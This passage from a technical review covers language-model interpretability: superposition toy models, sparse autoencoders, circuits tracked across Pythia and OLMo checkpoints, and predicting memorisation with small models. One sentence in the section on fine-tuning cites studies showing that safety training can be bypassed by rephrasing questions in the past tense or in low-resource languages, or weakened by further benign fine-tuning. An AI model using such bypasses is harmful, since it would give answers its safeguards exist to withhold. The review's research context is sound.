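Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1), or ½. One might expect the scores to fall smoothly as the features become rarer. Instead they clustered at a few fractions, each of which belonged to a regular shape: ¾ for a tetrahedron, ⅔ for a triangle, ½ for an opposite pair and ⅖ for a pentagon.

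The shapes form because features interfere less when they point away from one another. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calculates the best pentagon for data in which only one feature is active at a time. Each direction has length 1.17 and each bias is −0.28. When a feature is fully active, its own output is 1.17² − 0.28, or about 1.09. Its two neighbours, 72° away, each get an output of 1.17² × cos 72° − 0.28, or about 0.14. The totals for the two features on the far side are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero.

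*Spectral Superposition* (2026) partly explains why the shapes are so regular. It finds that trained toy networks use nearly all their capacity, and proves that if they used all of it, the features would have to split into groups that don't interfere with each other, with a regular arrangement inside each group.

Less uniform data distort the shapes. When one of the five features in a pentagon becomes slightly rarer, the others move towards it. When it becomes about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network achieves a lower loss by dropping it and arranging the other four as two opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry looked almost too elegant to be true and might be partly a quirk of their set-up. Researchers at Redwood Research reproduced several of the main results, but found that the boundaries between the arrangements looked quite different with activation functions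 (the nonlinear step) other than ReLU.

Networks have to compute with features as well as store them, so the researchers also trained networks to output the absolute value of each input. Computing this exactly takes two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. When the features were rare enough, a network with 40 neurons computed approximate absolute values for more than 40 features. Most of its neurons then responded to several features, much as neurons in language models do.

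### How the toy network learns

During training, features jumped from one value of D to another, and the loss dropped when they jumped. In a run with correlated features, the network first learned a linear compression of the data and later moved to a better arrangement that relied on the ReLU. Someone studying a checkpoint from the linear stage would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the finished network stored its features.

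Chen, Lau and colleagues studied the order of learning in a network with six features and two dimensions. They started many runs near a square arrangement to make the later steps easier to see. The loss stayed level while the network was near one polygon and fell when it moved to another. Each time the loss fell, the local learning coefficient (the measure of complexity from singular learning theory) rose.

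They also worked out which arrangement is most probable under Bayesian theory for a given amount of data. A pentagon that leaves out the sixth feature has a loss of 0.069 and a coefficient of 7, while a hexagon has a lower loss, 0.048, but a higher coefficient, 8.5. The theory predicted that the hexagon would become more probable than the pentagon at about 600 training examples. When the researchers sampled networks according to their Bayesian probabilities, this change occurred between 600 and 700 examples.

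The researchers, however, never saw gradient descent move a network from the pentagon to the hexagon, although they trained on 1,000 examples, enough for the theory to favour the hexagon. Some networks kept the pentagon and learned to give a constant guess for the sixth feature. This variant has the same coefficient as the hexagon but a higher loss, 0.062, so the hexagon is better on those two measures. The researchers suggest that the step to the hexagon may be possible but very unlikely at any given moment. Their analysis suggested that the steps gradient descent did take have Bayesian counterparts, except for two steps where it was inconclusive.

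Counting the non-zero columns of W can also overstate how many features the pentagon network represents. It represents five, but the sixth feature can have small, non-zero weights that have no effect because the negative biases cancel their contribution.

### From the toy to sparse autoencoders

If a language model stores features as the toy network does, researchers should be able to recover them from its activations. Elhage and colleagues recognised this as a sparse coding problem, in which data is described as combinations of a few items from a long list. Barez and colleagues trace the idea through decades of earlier research, so the toy model gave researchers a reason to apply an existing method to language models.

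The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that researchers train on the activations h of one layer:

z = ReLU(Eh + e) and h′ = Dz + d.

A common version minimises ‖h − h′‖² + λΣ|zᵢ|, where λ sets the strength of a penalty that keeps most entries of z at zero. Other versions keep only the few largest entries. z is much longer than h. Each entry of z, called a latent, is a candidate feature, and the matching column of D is its direction. The autoencoder is meant to undo the toy network's compression, where z corresponds to x and D to W.

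The method works when its assumptions are true. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier test on artificial data with known features. With a suitable penalty and enough latents, the autoencoders recovered those features almost perfectly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application of the method to language models. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. They have also used latents to steer models and to make them "unlearn" particular concepts.

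Results like these show that the latents are useful but are weak evidence that language models store features the way the toy network does. The penalty pushes z to be sparse whatever the activations are like. A direction can also be useful for steering a model even if the model's computation doesn't use it as a unit.

Elhage and colleagues offered more direct support. In their toy networks, rarer features led to more polysemantic neurons. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where the features are probably rarer (a floppy ear is less common than an edge). But polysemantic neurons may have other causes. A network could spread a few features over all its neurons without having more features than dimensions, and Heap and colleagues cite research suggesting that neurons can become polysemantic incidentally.

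Another difficulty is that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting weights can learn different features, according to evidence cited by Biderman and colleagues. The toy network has one correct list of features, which a good method should find every time. The assumption could still hold for a large model if it has far more features than any autoencoder has latents, so that each autoencoder finds a different selection. But then no single autoencoder would give a complete list of what the model represents.

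### Plausible features in untrained networks

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and, as a control, on versions of the same models with random weights. One version used the checkpoint from step 0, before any training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They also included a comparison that ought to fail, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same token produced a different input each time it appeared.

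To score a latent, they had another language model read passages that activated the latent and write an explanation of it. The model then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activated the latent. In many settings, latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks, while the noise comparison scored close to chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of random and trained networks about equally well by several measures.

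In random networks, the latents tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while in the trained model's later layers they responded to a wider range, which suggests more abstract features. The average explanation score did not reflect this difference, because an explanation like "active on the word *table*" is easy to check.

A line of algebra shows how a random network could have such latents. Suppose the activations have the form x = Dz + noise, where z is sparse. If a layer multiplies them by any matrix M, then

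Mx = (MD)z + M × noise,

which contains the same sparse z with different directions. Language is itself sparse, since most words are absent from most positions in a text, so a random network may just pass this structure on. Heap and colleagues found signs in small experiments that random layers can also add to the sparsity, and they left open which effect matters more.

This poses a problem for the argument from the toy model, where a network learns superposition because it has fewer dimensions than features. Finding sparse latents with plausible explanations is not enough to show that training produced superposition.

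Heap and colleagues discuss two studies with results different from theirs, which defenders of the method can cite. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that explanation scores distinguished well between trained and random one-layer transformers. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. The gap in scores was also wider in the smallest Pythia models. Heap and colleagues reply to the chess result that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, are not necessarily rare in the way that word meanings are. They criticize the average scores and recommend a random baseline as a routine check, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models.

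### Features that occur together

Features in the basic toy network occur independently, unlike words in real text. In the example with two features, suppose both are always active together or not at all. Storing them in opposite directions then gives a loss of p/3, because they cancel every time they occur. Dropping one of them also gives p/3, but storing both in the same direction gives only p/12. At p = 0.1, that is a loss of 0.0083 instead of 0.033. The best arrangement for rare features therefore changes from opposite directions to a shared one.

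Elhage and colleagues saw this in larger networks. When the networks had room, they stored correlated features at right angles. With less room, they stored these features side by side, and with even less, they merged them into one. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the invented features with lists of the words that occur in internet passages. They argue that the standard account, which treats interference as noise that the network must minimise and filter out, is incomplete for realistic data. Their networks formed circular arrangements and clusters of words with related meanings, especially when trained with weight decay. Researchers had already seen both structures in real language models, but the original toy model did not explain them.

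Circles also don't fit the idea that a feature is a single direction. Describing a number's position on one of the circles in a language model takes two coordinates, and neither means much alone. An autoencoder might divide the circle among many latents without showing that they belong together. According to Heap and colleagues, researchers now commonly understand features as low-dimensional subspaces, which can be planes as well as lines.

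The original paper's claim about superposition survives these revisions. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure about the geometry and the way the toy model learns. A network can still represent more features than it has dimensions when the features form clusters and circles instead of pentagons. However, the surviving claim is harder to test, because checking it directly would require counting a language model's features, and there is no agreed way to do that.

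### Larger models

In *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies should publish a small version of each of their largest models for safety research. As part of their case that findings transfer between sizes, they cite the toy model for the claim that small networks rely on superposition while larger ones gradually give each feature its own direction.

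The toy model doesn't establish whether superposition goes away with scale, which Elhage and colleagues list as an open question. When their networks had many more features to store than dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features stored, so each dimension still held as many features on average. Superposition would fade only if a model's dimensions grew faster than the number of features worth storing.

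The supply of features may be very large. Language models can give facts about people whose names presumably make up fewer than one in a million tokens, including several of the paper's researchers. Elhage and colleagues suggest that training models of different sizes and comparing their losses and how rarely their neurons activate might show how quickly the importance of features falls off. They also predict that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons for each token, should have less superposition than ordinary models, because their design already exploits the rarity of features in another way.

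## What saved checkpoints show about real language models

Solvable networks and toy models do not settle how a language model develops when trained on ordinary text. The evidence on this comes from a few model families with public checkpoints. The companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish theirs, and most developers of downloadable models release only the final weights. The models with public checkpoints are smaller and mostly older than the ones people use every day.

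### The open model families

*Pythia* (2023) presented the family of models that most of this research uses. The models have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and models of different sizes were trained on the same text in the same order, so researchers can compare small and large models without differences in the data. Each training step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and a full run of 143,000 steps covers about 300 billion. The developers saved checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps.

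| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Public checkpoints and runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | 154 checkpoints per run |
| PolyPythias | 14 million to 410 million | 45 extra runs, making ten seeds at each of five sizes |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | More than 500 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart |
| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | Checkpoints from pretraining, and separate models after each later stage |
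| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | All intermediate checkpoints, and the final model of every stage |

*PolyPythias* (2025) found that training was largely stable across random seeds, with some exceptions. The Allen Institute for AI began its own model family with *OLMo* (2024), and with *Olmo 3* (2025) it also published the training data for each stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists a few other fully open projects, such as Amber and SmolLM.

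Researchers rarely analyse every checkpoint. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), for example, used 30 of the 267 available for one OLMo model. Researchers can then tell only that a change happened somewhere between two sampled checkpoints, which late in training are often tens of billions of tokens apart.

### From single words to longer sequences

Researchers can measure how closely a language model resembles an n-gram model by calculating n-gram probabilities from word counts in its training text, where n is the length of the word sequence. With n = 5, for instance,

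P(mat | cat sat on the) = count(cat sat on the mat) / count(cat sat on the).

With n = 1, the calculation ignores the context and uses only how common each word is.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared these estimates with the predictions of 1,418 model instances, counting each checkpoint of each run separately. They included Pythia, models of the GPT-2 design, and 18 small models they trained themselves. Twelve of the 18 used Mamba or RWKV, which process text without a transformer's attention heads. In every family, the predictions first most closely matched the estimates based on single-word frequencies, then those based on two-word sequences, and so on up to five-word sequences. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones declined.

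The researchers then fitted an equation to each checkpoint:

log P(model) ≈ β₀ + β₁ log P(1-gram) + β₅ log P(5-gram) + βₛ × similarity,

where similarity measures how close the word's meaning is to that of the words before it. In the first phase, β₁ rises sharply. In the second, β₁ falls while β₅ rises, and in the third the coefficients settle. At the peak of the first phase, the equation explains between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. It explains less later, but never less than half after the earliest steps.

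A first-phase checkpoint is therefore easy to describe, but that description is wrong for the finished model. The fit declines most in the largest Pythia models, which begin to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks at the same time. Michaelov and colleagues infer that these models have started using more complex cues. But even late in training, simple frequency still has some influence, and the models give common words a higher probability than the five-word counts justify.

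These are stages of behaviour, and models with very different internal parts can go through them. From step 80 on, the predictions of the small transformer, Mamba and RWKV models correlated at 0.93 or more, although the Mamba and RWKV models can't contain the same circuits as the transformer. The researchers suggest that the task of predicting the next word may itself cause this sequence of stages. Their Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters and trained for only 4,000 steps, so it is less certain that larger models of these kinds go through the same stages.

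### A part that outlasts its behaviour

If a model stops predicting like a two-word counter, the parts that did the counting might become vestigial. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for these parts in Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to about a billion parameters. ("Bigram" is another name for a two-word sequence, though their sequences consisted of tokens.) They froze a model's weights and searched for a small subset that would predict like a bigram model when they set all the others to zero. The search minimised

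prediction mismatch + λ × share of weights kept,

so a larger λ forced it to find a smaller subset.

About ten million weights were enough to approximate bigram predictions at every model size. In the Pythia model with a billion parameters, 0.17% of the non-embedding weights gave predictions that had a correlation of 0.96 with bigram predictions. Most of the chosen weights were in the first MLP layer.

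The same search at earlier checkpoints showed that the subnetwork remains after the whole model becomes less like a bigram model. The whole model's resemblance peaked early, but the subnetwork was at its best more than 2,000 steps later, around step 4,000, which is less than 3% of the way through training. After that it became less compact. With 500,000 weights, the correlation fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that training partly adapts these weights for subtler predictions.

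The subnetwork still matters in the finished model. Removing it made the model repeat a single common token, while removing a random subset of weights with the same size and distribution across layers had almost no effect. A separate search for the weights most useful for reproducing the full model's predictions selected 38% of the bigram weights, about 15 times as many as chance would predict.

These results do not show that a finished model is a bigram model with additions. The search also finds a bigram subnetwork, though a weaker one, in a model with random weights, so finding one is not enough to show that training built it. The ablation is better evidence, but it shows only that the model depends on these weights, which may also serve other purposes by the end of training. In the full models, the first layer turns the representation of the current token sharply towards that of a likely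 next token. Later layers may rely on this step whatever the final prediction is, which would explain why removing it causes so much damage.

### The heads change but the algorithm stays

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, asked whether a circuit found at one point in training still describes the model later. They chose four tasks that even small models can learn:

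- completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", known as indirect object identification;
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence;
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32;
- choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet".

They tested these abilities in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in those with 70 million to 2.8 billion. To find a circuit, they estimated how much each connection between components mattered and kept the smallest set that retained at least 80% of the model's performance. They checked each set by replacing the activations in the rest of the network with those from a misleading sentence, such as one where Mary gives the drink.

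Models of different sizes mostly acquired the abilities after similar amounts of text, and the relevant heads appeared at about the same time or just before. Induction heads formed after about two billion tokens in most models. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence, formed after two to eight billion tokens. On the task with John and Mary, the two largest models learned at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model, and more slowly than the models between them in size.

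Individual heads changed roles during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after four billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, which helps with the year task by promoting the next item in a series, lost that role near the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 took it over. The model's performance hardly changed. A list of the important heads made at an early checkpoint would therefore have become partly outdated, and the model's answers would not have shown it.

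To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished model with 160 million parameters chooses "Mary". Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Another group, the S-inhibition heads, uses this information to steer the name movers away from John, and the name movers attend to Mary and copy her name. Copy suppression heads also lower the probability of the repeated name. For each of these steps, the researchers calculated

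share = effect of disabling the proposed heads / effect of disabling everything that could feed the same step.

The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act last. They stayed fairly steady from the time the circuit formed to the end of training, even while heads swapped roles. The same measures were also high in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, with small differences, such as the larger models using heads that detect duplicate words, which the smallest did not.

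This is good evidence for persistence and transfer, but it comes from one task in one model family. The researchers derived the algorithm from a finished model and tested earlier checkpoints only once every type of head was present, so they could not have detected a different algorithm that came earlier. Tigges and colleagues also expect that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may show less stability. Even the circuit for choosing pronouns changed considerably late in training. Copy suppression heads made the answer worse in the GPT-2 model where other researchers first described the circuit for John and Mary, but they helped in Pythia.

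### What it means for two models to share a mechanism

A head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 2 in layer 3 of one model to match head 2 in layer 3 of another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways mechanisms in two models may correspond. He tried two of them on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters.

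| Dimension | The mechanisms correspond if they | Result for previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | do the same job | Not tested |
| Development | form at a similar point in training | Very consistent |
| Position | occupy similar layers | Only partly consistent |
| Relation | connect to other parts in the same way | Not tested |
| Configuration | have a similar geometry in the weights or activations | Not tested |

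For a text of n tokens, Trott scored each head h by the average share of its attention that went to the token just before:

Rₕ = [1/(n − 1)] Σᵢ Aₕ(i, i − 1), with i running from 2 to n,

where Aₕ(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j. The highest score in each model rose steeply at around step 1,000, or about two billion tokens. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose faster and reached higher scores. The location varied much more. In the smallest models, the strongest head formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

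The correlations make the agreement in timing look a little more impressive than it is. Curves from different seeds correlated at 0.99 on average and those from different sizes at 0.95, but any two curves that stay low, rise once and then stay high will correlate strongly if they rise at about the same time. Most of the 16 checkpoints also came from the first 1,000 steps, so the study provided little evidence about whether heads swapped roles later, as they did in the study by Tigges and colleagues.

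Trott holds that two mechanisms must share a function to count as the same, and he treats the other dimensions as extra evidence. He acknowledges that his own case is incomplete by this standard because he measured where the heads attend and not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

### Word senses and a change of heads

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) tested function by studying how models use context to interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". People had rated how closely the word's meanings in such pairs of sentences were related. The distance between a model's two representations of the word accounted for 15% of the variation in these ratings for the finished Pythia model with 14 million parameters, and 52% for the one with 410 million. Human performance was 64%.

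Performance rose sharply at steps 1,000 and 2,000, as certain heads began to attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settled its meaning. In the smallest model, two heads in layer 3 did this most clearly, but changing the sentences showed that they were limited. With "friendly sort of lamb", one head still attended to "friendly", but the other mostly attended to "of". When a verb or another noun settled the meaning, different heads attended to it. In the larger model, some heads attended to the word that settled the meaning in all these cases.

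The researchers then disabled the heads at each checkpoint by replacing the weights that direct their attention. In the smallest model, this impaired performance much more than disabling other heads in the same layer. Early in training, the model depended more on the head that could find "friendly" at a distance, but later it depended more on the one that mostly attends to the previous word. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton". Here, a sound ablation at an early checkpoint would have given the wrong answer about the finished model. Researchers have asked whether induction heads similarly give way to function vector heads, whose output encodes the task shown in the prompt.

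Results from the smallest model also did not generalize well to the larger one, which has 410 million parameters. Disabling six of the larger model's most reliable heads had only a tiny average effect, and no detectable effect in the layer that performed best. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, so several may do the same job. Performance improved at similar times in all nine other seeds of the smallest model, but the main head was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the rest.

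### Following features through training

Attention heads are easy to track across checkpoints because each has a fixed place in the network. Features are harder to track because each is a direction in the activations, and that direction may change as the weights change. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint to list its features, but separate autoencoders can find different features even in the same model. A feature missing from one checkpoint's list may therefore still be present in the model.

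A crosscoder avoids this by using a single list for all the checkpoints. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations of successive checkpoints on the same text, it calculates

z = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + … + e) and h′ₜ = Dₜz + dₜ.

Each checkpoint t has its own matrix Dₜ, but all checkpoints share the latents z. If a latent's column has a length near zero in D₁ and a substantial length in D₂, the feature probably formed between those checkpoints. If the column keeps its length and points elsewhere, the model still represents the feature, but in a new direction. This method lets researchers measure the formation, consolidation and drift of features, which Barez and colleagues list as topics in the study of learning dynamics.

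Crosscoders have their own sources of error. The usual sparsity penalty grows with the length of the columns, so training may shrink a short column to zero and make a weak feature look absent from a checkpoint. A latent may also merge two features that occur together at one stage of training but separately later. As with ordinary autoencoders, researchers have to intervene on a feature to find out whether the model uses it, and with crosscoders they have to do so at each checkpoint.

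### After pretraining

Tigges and colleagues stopped at the end of pretraining, as did Chang and Bergen, but people mostly use models that have been trained further. Developers commonly start with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then train the model to prefer better answers to worse ones, and may finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The two studies do not show which mechanisms remain after these stages.

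Some indirect evidence suggests that much of what a model learns in pretraining survives fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues cite several studies in which users could bypass safety fine-tuning by asking a question in the past tense or in a language with little training data, and in which further fine-tuning on harmless examples could weaken it. If the safety training had erased the model's ability to give harmful answers, a change of tense could not have restored it. Similarly, GPT-2 XL learned to add during fine-tuning but relied on number representations from pretraining.

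However, an ability can survive while the attention heads responsible for it change, as happened repeatedly during pretraining. Fine-tuning might also leave a circuit intact but stop it from affecting most answers, for example by strengthening a competing circuit. A researcher who had found the circuit in the pretrained model would then misjudge what it does in the assistant, even though it is still there.

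The OLMo releases allow a more direct test. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists separate OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models for each main stage of further training, from the pretrained model to the final assistant. Researchers could identify a circuit in the pretrained model, then run the same ablations on the model from each later stage. If an ablation stopped having an effect after reinforcement learning, for example, they would know to examine that stage.

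Checkpoints also exist within some stages. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used all the checkpoints released for the final, instruction-following version of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They run from step 60 to step 360, whereas pretraining took more than 900,000 steps. Such a short stage leaves little time for elaborate new mechanisms to form, so it plausibly mostly adjusts existing ones. But steps in different stages are not equivalent, and a small change to the weights can change which of two existing mechanisms determines the answer.

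### What observation alone cannot establish

Every model that Michaelov and colleagues examined went through the word-sequence stages before it learned more abstract patterns. These stages may be necessary for the later learning, or the simple patterns may come first only because they quickly reduce the loss in predicting the next word of ordinary text, which all these models were trained to do. More checkpoints of the same kind can't separate these explanations. Researchers would need to prevent a model from learning the simple patterns and see whether the later abilities still developed.

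The causes of the regular timing are just as hard to identify. Pythia models of different sizes may form the same heads at the same time because they were trained on the same text, or because they share other training settings. The models that Michaelov and colleagues trained, and the GPT-2 models, generally entered each phase in fewer steps than Pythia, although they used only about a quarter as many tokens per step. So neither the number of steps nor the number of tokens determines the timing, but this comparison doesn't show what does, because the families also differed in their training text and in other respects.

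Regular timing may still help with forecasting, which doesn't require knowing the cause. Ablations at successive checkpoints go beyond observation by showing which parts a model depends on at each stage. But they can't show what the model would have developed if one of those parts had never formed, because every later checkpoint comes from a run in which that part formed.

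## Can early checkpoints or small models forecast the finished model?

Training a leading language model costs too much to repeat whenever the result disappoints, so developers want to predict what the finished model will be like. They can examine its early checkpoints, or train a smaller model to the end and assume the large one will resemble it. Researchers use the same two methods to explain finished models, but forecasts are easier to check than explanations.

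### Which passages will a model memorise?

Language models can reproduce some passages of their training text word for word, which is a problem if a passage contains someone's address or copyrighted material. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) tests whether developers can predict which passages a model will memorise without completing the whole training run. The paper counts a passage as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens of it, produces the next 32 exactly. It mainly tries to predict what the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model will memorise, using that model's earlier checkpoints and smaller, fully trained Pythia models.

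The forecast was that the finished model would memorise whatever the checkpoint or small model had memorised. They scored it in two ways:

precision = passages memorised by both / passages memorised by the predictor

recall = passages memorised by both / passages memorised by the finished model

Suppose the finished model memorises 1,000 passages. At the rates in the study, the smallest predictor, with 70 million parameters, memorises about 206 passages, and 197 of them are among the 1,000. Its precision is therefore 0.956, but its recall is only 0.197, because the finished model memorises about 800 passages that the small one does not. A developer who wants to be sure that the finished model will not memorise an address needs a predictor with high recall.

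All the Pythia models train on the same number of tokens, so a model with half the parameters takes about half the compute. This makes it possible to compare the two routes at similar cost:

| Predictor | Share of the 12-billion model's training compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, 1.4 billion | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| Checkpoint of the 12-billion model | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
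| Finished model, 2.8 billion | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| Checkpoint of the 12-billion model | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| Finished model, 6.9 billion | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| Checkpoint of the 12-billion model | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |

The smaller finished models had higher recall than the checkpoints while using the same compute or less. The comparison is inexact because the checkpoint figures cover only text that the earliest checkpoint had already seen, but the researchers' own comparison by compute gave a similar result. With more than about 10% of the full model's training compute, the best predictor was the smallest model that could use all the compute available. With less than 1%, larger models did better, though no predictor trained with so little compute had good recall. The researchers concluded that neither method is reliable unless the developer uses a sizeable fraction of the full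 model's training compute.

In a first draft of their 2023 paper, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues reported that checkpoints were better predictors than small models, with recall above 0.9 even for the earliest checkpoint. This result came from an error in their analysis code. In the corrected table for the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures are the same but precision and recall are swapped. The 2026 position paper by Biderman and colleagues still repeats the claim that checkpoints predict better, although it also calls the method insufficient and the question open.

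The same position paper suggests why early checkpoints fail to predict much of what the finished model memorises. Some text that seems memorised is instead reconstructed because it follows a template, and even true memorisation depends on general language ability, which is still improving at an early checkpoint. The paper also reports later evidence that models are more likely to memorise text they encounter late in training. This undermines one of the 2023 proposals, to put sensitive passages at the start of training as an early warning, because moving a passage there might itself make the model less likely to memorise it.

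Later studies found earlier signals of memorisation, but they haven't yet solved the problem of predicting it. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) tracked the loss on passages that Pythia eventually memorised. The loss on one group of these passages separated from the loss on comparison passages by step 256, and the loss on another group did so by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. However, the researchers already knew which passages the model would memorise, and a difference between group averages doesn't show that a developer could pick out the individual passages in advance.

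*A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) trained a separate transformer to predict memorisation from context, and found the task easier for passages that the model had not memorised. *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) reports accurate predictions after 0.2 to 0.4 of a pass through the data. Its method takes about as much computation as two thirds of a pass, compared with 100 passes for the standard method of training 100 comparison models. This result applies to fine-tuning a model to sort texts into categories, which is a different problem from pretraining.

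### Choosing training data with small models

Developers more often use small models to choose between options, such as two collections of training text. They only need to predict which option will make the large model better, not how good that model will be.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice with 1,050 models, trained on 25 text collections at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each combination of collection and size. For every pair of collections, the study checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better model at 1 billion parameters, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

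Models with 150 million parameters picked the right collection in about 80% of pairs. They were wrong on about 60 of the 300 possible pairs, compared with about 150 for random guessing. Larger models in this study also trained on proportionally more text, so training a model with 150 million parameters took only about 2% of the compute used for the largest. Some of the errors probably matter little, because accuracy at the largest size could vary by a couple of percentage points between seeds and some pairs must be close to ties.

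Checkpoints and finished models did equally well here when they had used the same compute. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to models of several sizes and extending the curve to the largest. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the small models.

The error rate depended heavily on the benchmark. Very small models gave useful rankings for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only checkpoints of the largest models gave better than trivial rankings. Some forecasts improved when the researchers measured how much probability a small model gave to the correct answer, not just how often it chose that answer. A small model may fail every programming problem and still give correct programs a little more probability after training on better data. With such measures, forecasts using 0.01% of the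 compute were more than 80% accurate on several benchmarks, including two programming tests. All these results are for a target model with 1 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

### Tuning and extrapolation

Small models can also mislead because they are hard to train well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied the usual scaling law

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

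where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the loss that would remain however large both became. They fitted it to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million.

The result depended mainly on how many combinations of training settings, such as step size, were tried at each model size. No law was visible with 4 combinations, a rough one appeared with 64, and it became accurate only with 256. In the smallest models, 7.9% of random combinations came within a fixed distance of the best loss, compared with 28.1% in models with 134 million parameters. Four random tries therefore have about a 28% chance of finding at least one good combination at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. A researcher who tries only a few combinations may conclude that an idea fails in small models when only the settings were bad.

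Even a well-fitted law becomes unreliable far beyond the data. At very large sizes the terms with A and B shrink and the forecast depends on E, but estimates of E from separate sets of 128 runs per size differed widely. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep its activations in a manageable range. One position was better at every size they studied. The fitted laws predicted that the other would eventually overtake it if each position had its own E, but not if they shared one. They favoured the first position partly because it was easier to tune.

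Researchers had already settled that question in favour of the same design, and a single correct answer can't be compared with the 80% in *DataDecide*. Lourie and colleagues also limit their method to changes in the model. They rely on evidence that models with the same loss have similar abilities, which holds only if the training data stay the same. They say small experiments have limited ability to predict the effects of changing the data. *DataDecide* is more hopeful, but only about choosing between datasets when the target model is modest in size.

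### Why small models miss what large ones learn

Some things that a large model learns may be absent from a small one however long it trains. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trace this to competition between common and rare tasks. They first analysed a toy network that learns many tasks at once and has room for only N features. They proved that the best such network keeps the N features with the highest utility, where

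utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature within the task.

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the examples and another 5%, and the features of each have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05, so it comes fifth. A network with room for only four features learns nothing of the rare task, although it could learn that task well if trained on it alone. With room for a fifth, it would also learn the rare task's best feature.

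The researchers then withheld a rare task for long stretches of training and presented it in concentrated batches, keeping its overall frequency the same. Small networks picked up the task briefly after each batch and lost it as training on the common tasks continued. Large networks kept some of what they learned and built on it at the next batch. According to Huang and colleagues, a large network has already learned most of what the common tasks require, so training on them changes its weights less and overwrites less of the rare task.

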